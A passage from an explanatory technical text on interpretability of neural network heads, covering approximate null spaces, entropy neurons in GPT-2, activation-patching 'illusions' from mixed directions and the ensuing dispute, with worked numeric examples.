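A language model also ends in a linear head. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The head computes one logit for each possible next token, like the head of an image classifier with tens of thousands of classes.

### The approximate null space of a token head

GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, has 768 features and 50,257 possible tokens, so, as with ViT-B/16, the shape of its head doesn't guarantee a null space. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) computed the head's singular values and found that they drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768. About a dozen directions, or 1.6% of the feature space, therefore form an approximate null space.

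Stolfo and colleagues explain why training leaves a dozen directions with almost no effect on the logits by pointing to layer normalisation, the step just before the head. In GPT-2, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Layer normalisation takes the final total x, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset, as in vision transformers. The division fixes the size of the vector, so if one component of x grows, the others come out smaller.

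The three-feature head, with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), shows why it matters where an edit takes place. For simplicity, suppose the normalisation only divides by the root mean square of the entries, as in the language model LLaMA 2. Before normalisation, the first two entries are fixed at 2 and 1, and only the third changes.

| Third number before normalisation | Vector after normalisation | Logits | Probability of the first token |
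|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.55, 0.77, 0) | (1.55, 0.77) | 0.68 |
| 3 | (0.93, 0.46, 1.39) | (0.93, 0.46) | 0.61 |
| 12 | (0.28, 0.14, 1.70) | (0.28, 0.14) | 0.54 |

Changing the third number after normalisation doesn't affect the logits. Increasing it before normalisation shrinks both logits and makes the model less confident. The tokens stay in the same order because normalisation divides every logit by the same number. In GPT-2, however, the learned offset adds a separate constant to each logit, which could change the order when two logits are close.

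The third number affects the logits only through its absolute value, so −3 and 3 give the same logits. In the image example, its sign identified the class, and the normalisation would carry none of that information to the output.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Each layer of GPT-2 contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which computes the activations of 3,072 hidden neurons and multiplies them by an output matrix. Each neuron thus multiplies a fixed vector, its output weights, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

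Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in the last layer with large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. They called these entropy neurons because changing their activations mainly changes the output's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so Stolfo and colleagues inferred that these neurons must be useful in some other way.

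To isolate the effect of normalisation, they replaced a neuron's activation n with its average n̄. If w is the vector of output weights, the final residual vector becomes

x′ = x + (n̄ − n)w

They measured the average absolute change in the loss in two ways. The total effect uses the normal calculation. The direct effect uses x′ but divides by the standard deviation of the original x, so the change in scale can't affect the loss. The share of the effect that comes from the change in scale is 1 − direct/total.

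Suppose a neuron's activation raises the third number in the table above to 12, while its average activation would make it 3. Replacing the activation with its average raises the probability of the first token from 0.54 to 0.61. If the divisor stays at its original value, the logits don't change, so the direct effect is zero.

Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, which was sometimes only a small fraction of it. But they did not match the neurons by the size of their weights, and large weights alone would change the scale more.

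Stolfo and colleagues also found that the neurons whose output weights lie most in the approximate null space have the largest share of their effect through the scale. The algebra nearly guarantees this, because such neurons can have little direct effect. It doesn't guarantee that training produces such neurons or that they matter much for the output. Stolfo and colleagues found them in GPT-2 Small and Medium, two sizes of Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B, with effects that varied between models. In LLaMA 2 7B, replacing these neurons' activations with their averages changed the entropy but rarely changed the most likely token.

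The largest reported effect comes from repeated text. GPT-2 Small read passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, which makes the second half easy to predict. Capping one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first half reduced the entropy in the second half by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the neuron's activity slightly raised the loss when the model was right and prevented much larger losses when the model was confidently wrong.

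The neuron's activation also depends on attention heads that detect repetition. When Stolfo and colleagues forced one of these heads to attend only to the first token, the activation dropped significantly. The approximate null component before normalisation therefore contains information that mainly affects the model's confidence and has little effect on which token it ranks highest.

### Patching along a mixed direction

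The MLPs in a language model have large exact null spaces. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions, or 75%, have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that these null spaces can mislead researchers trying to locate a concept in a network.

The method in question is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one input, stores some of its activations, and inserts them while the model processes another input. If the output changes as expected, the inserted activations seem to contain the relevant concept. The researcher can also patch a single direction v of length one. If a is the activation vector for the input that receives the patch and a′ the one for the source input, the result is

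a + (v·a′ − v·a)v

The patch can change the output only if the two inputs differ along v and the output depends on v. A mixed direction can meet each condition through a different part. One part, called causally disconnected, differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other, called dormant, could affect the output but hardly varies on real inputs.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input. It turns x into the hidden numbers (x, 0, x) and computes the output with weights (0, 2, 1). The first hidden number is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third transmits x. Here are the results of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

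| Part patched | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| First and second numbers together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching the diagonal direction has the same effect on the output as patching the third number, even though it leaves the third number unchanged. The two inputs differ by 4 in the first number, and the patch changes the second number by half of that difference, which the output weight then doubles. Patching the first and second numbers separately has no effect.

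### The experiment with names

The main experiment tested GPT-2 Small on sentences that mention two people and then repeat one name, such as "Anna and Tom were at home. Tom handed a cup to". The correct continuation is the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups but seemed to contribute little.

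Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent, to look for the signal both in the hidden neurons of this MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and tested the directions on new names and sentence templates. The table shows how much each patch lowered the log-odds of the correct name over the other. A drop of 100% would make the two names equally likely.

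| What they patched | Average drop in log-odds | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

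In the MLP, one direction has a much larger effect than the whole set of neurons that contains it, and removing the direction's null-space part eliminates most of that effect. The null-space part also distinguishes the two orders of names more clearly than the row-space part. This is consistent with the mixed direction in the small network. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the MLP has learned.

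The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect without its null-space part, which here means the part that three of the later attention heads ignore. Patching the null-space part still lowers the log-odds by 13.9%, presumably because other parts of the model use it.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, give the wrong city for a landmark. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue that mixed directions should be common. An MLP's hidden neurons usually retain most of the information in the residual stream, including information that the MLP doesn't use, and its output matrix can usually produce any vector in the residual stream. Almost any MLP between two communicating components therefore has both parts of a mixed direction available. They recommend patching the residual stream instead,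 because all earlier layers have to pass information through it. They also recommend checking the result by other means.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, reject the idea that these results are illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary along null directions, so a direction that faithfully represents a concept will often have a null-space part.

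Their counterexample is the third number in the copying network, which does transmit the input. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) relative to the output weights (0, 2, 1). They calculate that patching the row-space part from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject this direction.

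That calculation omits a step the patching formula requires, which is rescaling the row-space part to length one. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the direction passes. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the discrepancy larger. But the rescaled test isn't much help in this network, because the diagonal direction passes too. The row space has only one dimension, so every direction that affects the output has the same row-space part after rescaling.

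Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the small network are artificial, since the diagonal direction can take the place of the third number after a rotation of the hidden numbers. Their case for an illusion in GPT-2 therefore depends on treating attention heads and MLPs as separate units and on the evidence that this MLP contributes little to the task.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2, because the patch in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of answers. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the log-odds can fall by 50% when a probability changes only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the model in the experiment started with average odds of about 33 to 1, so a 46.7% drop in the log-odds would reduce the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, a substantial change even if the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that three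 components with effects of this size would be enough to flip the answer.

The objection to the experiment with facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so a successful patch may not generalise. The experiment with names avoided this problem by using separate test sentences.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in the experiment with names, patching along their best directions flipped 70% of answers when done in the residual stream and 4% when done in the MLP, close to the original results. Both groups find that patching works well in the residual stream, but they disagree about what the weaker effect in the MLP means.

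Makelov and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate response. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, whose main text keeps the term "illusion" but does not discuss the reply. Nanda later wrote in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* that the illusion comes up in practice, especially when researchers apply DAS to individual layers instead of the residual stream.

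### The same mistakes in image classifiers

A mixed direction can also mislead researchers at the last layer of an image classifier. Suppose the head outputs class A if the sum of the first two features is positive and class B if it is negative. An image of class A has features (2, 0, 3) and an image of class B has (−2, 0, −3). The third feature is null, and the second is dormant because it is 0 for both images.

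Patching from B into A along the direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 changes the features to (2, −3, 0), and the head now predicts B. This does not show that the head normally uses this direction to recognise the class. Patching the second or third feature alone changes nothing, and the first feature, which the head does use, is still 2.

Correlation with the class and effect on the output therefore need separate tests. A probe on the null component can test for correlation. To test for an effect, one can patch only the row-space part and check whether the logits change as much as they did with the full direction. Steering in SING avoids the problem at the final layer because it projects each change onto the null space, which removes any dormant row-space part.

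Where the edit is made matters in image classifiers too. In a vision transformer with layer normalisation before the head, a change made before the normalisation can alter the logits even if it lies along one of the head's null directions. One exception is adding the same constant to every feature, because layer normalisation subtracts the mean.

ResNet-50 has no normalisation between its penultimate features and its head, but an edit along an ignored direction can still change the logits if it is made before the last ReLU. The earlier head, with rows (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), ignores multiples of (1, 1, 1). If the values before ReLU at a single image position are (4, 1, −2), ReLU turns them into (4, 1, 0), which gives logits (3, 1). Adding (1, 1, 1) after ReLU leaves the logits at (3, 1). Adding it before ReLU gives (5, 2, −1), which ReLU turns into (5, 2, 0), and the logits change to (3,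 2).
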